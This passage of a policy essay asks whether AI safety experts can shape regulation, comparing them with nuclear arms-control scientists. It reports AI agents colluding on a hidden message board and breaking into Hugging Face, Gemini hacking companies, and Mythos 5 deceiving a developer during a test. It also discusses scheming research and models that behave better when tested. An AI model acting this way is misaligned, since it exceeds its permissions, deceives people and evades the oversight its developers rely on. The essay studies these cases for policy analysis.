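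In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" into their models. Jay Obernolte used the break-in to argue for more money for the government's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, citing recent warnings of existential risk (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). His inquiry is fairly good evidence that the experts' explanation had reached someone with power.

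The attorneys general, however, relied on existing laws. In their August letter, they said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes, which a prosecutor can enforce regardless of their views on superintelligence.

The crisis also gave outside experts unusual access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted to cheat on the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mostly seemed to want to learn how it was scored.

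This supports Cross's view that a group must establish its reputation before a crisis to have a role in it. But Haas's theory concerns leaders who turn to experts, and here the company under investigation let the experts in.

Not everyone accepted the experts' interpretation either. Otto (2026) reported in *OpenAI* that OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of both security and alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) blamed the company's choices about what to build and how to test it. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of a model "going rogue" shifted the blame away from the people who had set up the experiment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought existing cybersecurity laws were probably enough, according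 to Bolt (2026) in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need*.

Most of these accounts are compatible, since a careless company can lose control of a system that also does things nobody asked for. But they lead to different policies. People who see a security lapse will want better security and perhaps a fine, while those who see an alignment failure may want to stop training the next model until researchers understand what went wrong.

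More incidents followed. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* lists disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, which Google confirmed only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had entered a health statistics portal in June.

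Leaders therefore had both a crisis and plenty of uncertainty. Yet two months after the break-in, President Trump was still citing China to defend light regulation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*. The voluntary White House accord came a week later. This evidence supports Cross more than Haas. The crisis got the experts a hearing and gave lawmakers a reason to act, but it did not make the president more willing to follow the experts' advice.

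### A study of the field's culture

Cross considers cohesion the most important condition and thinks it depends partly on a common culture. The closest thing to an ethnography of AI safety is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began the research for it in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Ahmed explained on Overthink's *Episode 101* that they looked for who did AI safety work by starting with the people and projects that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund supported.

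To learn how social and intellectual habits kept the community going, they then studied four settings in which members recruit each other and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student eventually notices that the same community has shaped these choices and is starting to shape government policy.

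Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping movements have merged into one epistemic community. These include effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Recruitment and research reinforce each other because the forums attract newcomers who then write the work discussed there. Ahmed told Overthink that many members had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy and read the same few books. They often posted research online without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

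The community also kept growing after it lost a major donor, Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors why their study would matter if the community dissolved within a year.

The study gives clearer evidence of a shared culture than of a shared policy. It defines an epistemic community by common values and ways of producing knowledge, whereas Haas also requires agreement on causes and on what to do. The settings it examined probably made the field look more uniform than it is, because the most committed members gather on forums and enter prize competitions. Researchers who joined the field late, or who test models for a government, would be less visible there. Ahmed is also openly critical of the field.

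But people much closer to the field describe it in similar terms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share funders, offices and homes, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that academics had long been as suspicious of the field as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

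Cross would count much of what critics call insularity as cohesion. People who know and trust each other can exchange results in a day and agree on a statement while it can still influence a decision. Their closeness becomes a disadvantage later, when they have to persuade people who don't share their assumptions.

### How much do the experts disagree?

A common culture has not led experts to agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, most of whom did not specialise in safety. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 per cent or more.

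Specialists disagree too. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, found more dissent than its author had expected. Experts also argue about which research is worth doing. Many young researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model's internal parts do, but Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided".

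A related dispute concerns "scheming", in which a model hides its aims from its developers. In a 2025 paper that Transformer quotes, a group of researchers compared the evidence for scheming with studies from the 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language. The ape researchers had read too much into what the animals did, partly because they hoped to find language. The critics of the scheming research accept that scheming could be serious, and want stricter experiments for that reason.

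Some philosophers argue that governments should act despite the disagreement. ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, a talk announcement, gives a version of this argument based on expected value. Suppose a minister sees a 5 per cent chance that the most worried researchers are right, and a precaution that costs 1 would prevent a loss of 1,000 if they are. The expected loss from doing nothing is 50, so the precaution is worth taking even though the researchers are probably wrong.

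The argument is weaker when the precaution itself carries a large risk. If slowing down also creates a 5 per cent chance that China wins a race, and the minister considers that just as bad, the two risks cancel out. The minister also cannot use the calculation to determine which experts' precaution will work.

The AI safety field's longest-running dispute is with researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination by hiring software or wrongful arrests based on face recognition. Ahmed complains in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the safety field receives far more money than work on these harms. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that non-profits aligned with the safety field were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much room that left for other views.

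The two camps agree on some points. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, wants engineers to build AI for specific tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control a narrow tool more easily. Many AI safety experts would agree, though usually because they fear superintelligence, a fear Burrell does not share.

At the end of July, after the break-in, dozens of groups and academics urged Congress to investigate OpenAI and criticised the lack of enforceable safety standards. The signatories included people from both camps, among them Public Citizen, a consumer group, and The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced systems. They did not need to agree on how AI might cause a catastrophe to make this demand together.

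More recently, the safety field itself has divided. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

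In 2023 the same organisation had welcomed the signature of Anthropic's chief executive on its statement about extinction. Many safety researchers work at Anthropic, some because they think a careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer. The signatories of the new statement ranged from safety researchers to "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster, so they formed a coalition against one company rather than a united field. Officials will find it harder to treat the experts as one group when some of the best known have publicly condemned the employer of many others.

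### Inside or outside the companies

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that safety staff improve their employers' reputations and help make the next model good enough to sell, whatever they say in private. They also cannot speak freely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked research before publication, mostly for how it would look. Researchers began to avoid projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about AI's benefits than about its dangers.

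The usual reply is that insiders have the knowledge and can change how a company trains and tests its models. No outsider could have brought about OpenAI's delay of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, which the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) attributes to safety concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

But outsiders have sometimes noticed things that insiders missed. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports his view that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed this activity. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May incident, and has admitted that some early signals should have prompted a faster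 response. Wiedermann-Moeller could find these signs because the agents had left traces on computers outside OpenAI, but he could not have seen anything that stayed inside the company.

Belfield's analysis of bargaining power helps explain why both choices can work. He borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", trying to change an organisation from within, and "exit", leaving it. Managers take voice more seriously when they fear exit, and could ignore objections if no worried researcher ever left. But if every worried researcher left at once, the companies would lose skills they need and nobody inside would remain to object. The resignations of September 2026 probably strengthened the position of those who stayed, for as long as the companies find them hard to replace. That advantage will shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

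Some experts have tried to gain inside knowledge without becoming employees. Wijk and colleagues had access to OpenAI's premises, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. METR now wants outsiders to investigate serious incidents routinely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these investigators would try to trace an agent's behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedy deals with the cause. The investigations could take months, and developers can refuse them.

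Few experts have both independence and first-hand knowledge. University researchers are freer to speak but usually lack access to the newest models, company staff have access but less freedom, and most non-profits depend on a few donors. The nuclear physicists also faced security restrictions, but the scientists who argued against missile defence could calculate what a missile would do without a company's permission.

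### What tests can show

AI safety experts can measure dangerous abilities better than they can measure safety. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network. The model invented false identities and tried to trick a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. One such test is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, and officials can understand the result without a theory.

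Showing that a model will *not* do something is much harder. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains that most AI research reports average performance, but a safety claim has to cover the worst case. A score of 99.9 per cent would be excellent in most of the field, but for safety the remaining 0.1 per cent matters most.

If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 attempts. If it then handles a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times daily. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use and that the model does not behave better when it detects a test.

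Aircraft regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they can draw on long experience of how parts wear out and fail. Navaie cites this figure as an analogy but thinks a similar number wouldn't make sense for AI yet, because nobody has comparable records and the models keep changing.

Researchers also seldom check each other's safety claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine did discuss their limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even 28 per cent would be low for researchers who want governments to rely on their results.

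AI safety experts can give a minister good reason to worry about a model, but they cannot yet say with much confidence what would make it safe enough to release. Seismologists in the 1980s, by contrast, could tell Congress roughly how many monitoring stations were needed to detect a nuclear test of a given size.

### Opponents who put competition first

The main opponents of binding rules are companies that want to release products quickly and officials who want to stay ahead of China. They were winning before the break-in. In his June 2026 executive order, Trump asked developers for 30 days of government access to a new model, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change the industry's "latest victory".

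Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* instead calls the order a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Both descriptions may be right, and the second suggests that the experts' opponents are divided. FedScoop reports that the administration had also used export controls to hold back two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over security concerns. The government thus rejects regulation in general but will restrict a particular model when it sees a threat to national security.

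The break-in did not unite officials behind the experts. When Trump signed the accord in September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

Ahmed, who also studies Chinese technology policy, thinks the idea of a race serves the people who promote it. She points to the 1980s, when Japan planned a large AI programme to support a shrinking workforce and care for the elderly. Some people in the US military and at Stanford presented it as a military threat, which helped raise money for American research. She adds that people she asks in China often say a race with the United States doesn't drive the discussion there. The idea could still be true even if it serves its promoters, and American and Chinese companies plainly do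 compete.

Experts have done best where their proposals suited these opponents' aims. Testing AI models for hacking ability helps an official who fears a cyberattack on the power grid, and an external auditor costs a large company little. A slowdown in AI development would threaten both the lead over China and the companies' sales. As in the nuclear cases, a proposal's fit with leaders' aims predicts its success better than the strength of the evidence for it does.

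### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) reports that some scholars think the nuclear comparison helps in understanding strategic competition, while others think it distracts from the new rules that AI needs. Four differences between the two cases matter for judging the experts' chances.

Physicists who wanted to stop nuclear tests had to persuade only a few leaders, because governments owned the nuclear weapons. Private companies develop frontier AI, so AI safety experts have to influence several companies as well as political leaders. This gives them more places to apply pressure, including from within as employees of those companies, but a company that agrees to be careful may lose customers to one that does not.

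AI is also useful to almost everyone. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Ending atmospheric nuclear tests reduced fallout without depriving the public of anything, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that destroyed ozone. No substitute for a frontier model provides the same benefits without the same abilities. Rules aimed at dangerous uses can therefore win support more easily than limits on the technology itself.

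AI changes faster than experts can agree about it. In 1983 Massachusetts health officials could still base their brochure on the attack that Boston doctors had described in 1962, because a large nuclear bomb did much the same damage as before. AI researchers often cannot wait even three months for a fast conference to publish a paper. Rapid change keeps reopening the debate, so experts who missed one chance to shape the rules may soon get another. But a carefully negotiated test may be too easy by the time a law requires it.

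Finally, AI safety experts do not agree on what a catastrophe would look like, whereas everyone who read about Hiroshima knew roughly what a nuclear war would do. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine that destroys humanity while trying to make as many paperclips as possible. It was meant to show that a system can be dangerous without being malicious, but it would be hard to persuade a budget committee with it. Other experts worry most about engineered viruses, or about people gradually handing over control to AI. Maas expects many military AI systems to suffer "normal accidents", unintended failures that arise from a system's complexity, and so doubts promises of meaningful human control.

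The break-in gave the experts the vivid example they had lacked. But it was an example of hacking, and governments responded with subpoenas, cybersecurity measures and promises to control agents better. Experts who fear something much larger still have to explain how hacking could lead to it.

### The conditions in December 2026

The table shows which of the ten conditions from the nuclear cases hold for AI safety experts. It also includes independence, which mattered less in the nuclear cases, when few experts had a financial stake in the outcome. The marks are for influence on national governments, especially the US federal government. Experts have found US state governments easier to influence.

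| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders uncertain or in crisis | Met | The break-in and later incidents alarmed both parties in Congress |
| Access to those who decide | Partly met | Many governments consult experts, but company executives have better access to the US president |
| Early timing | Partly met | Federal rules are still open, but companies already depend on selling the technology |
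| Cohesion among the experts | Partly met | They share a culture and a general concern, but disagree about the size of the risk, the remedy and Anthropic |
| Weak or divided opponents | Partly met | Officials are divided, but opponents of binding rules have the president's support and plenty of money |
| Measurable evidence | Partly met | Tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot show that a model is safe |
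| Fit with leaders' aims | Partly met | Cybersecurity tests fit; a slowdown does not |
| Partners on both sides | Partly met | Chinese and Western scientists meet, but none of them is known to have a leader's ear as Velikhov did |
| Professional standing | Met | Leading figures have won computing's highest prize, though some academics distrust the wider field |
| Checkable proposal | Partly met | Outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor, but cannot yet verify limits on training |
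| Independence | Unmet | Those who know most work for developers or need their permission, and many others share a few donors |
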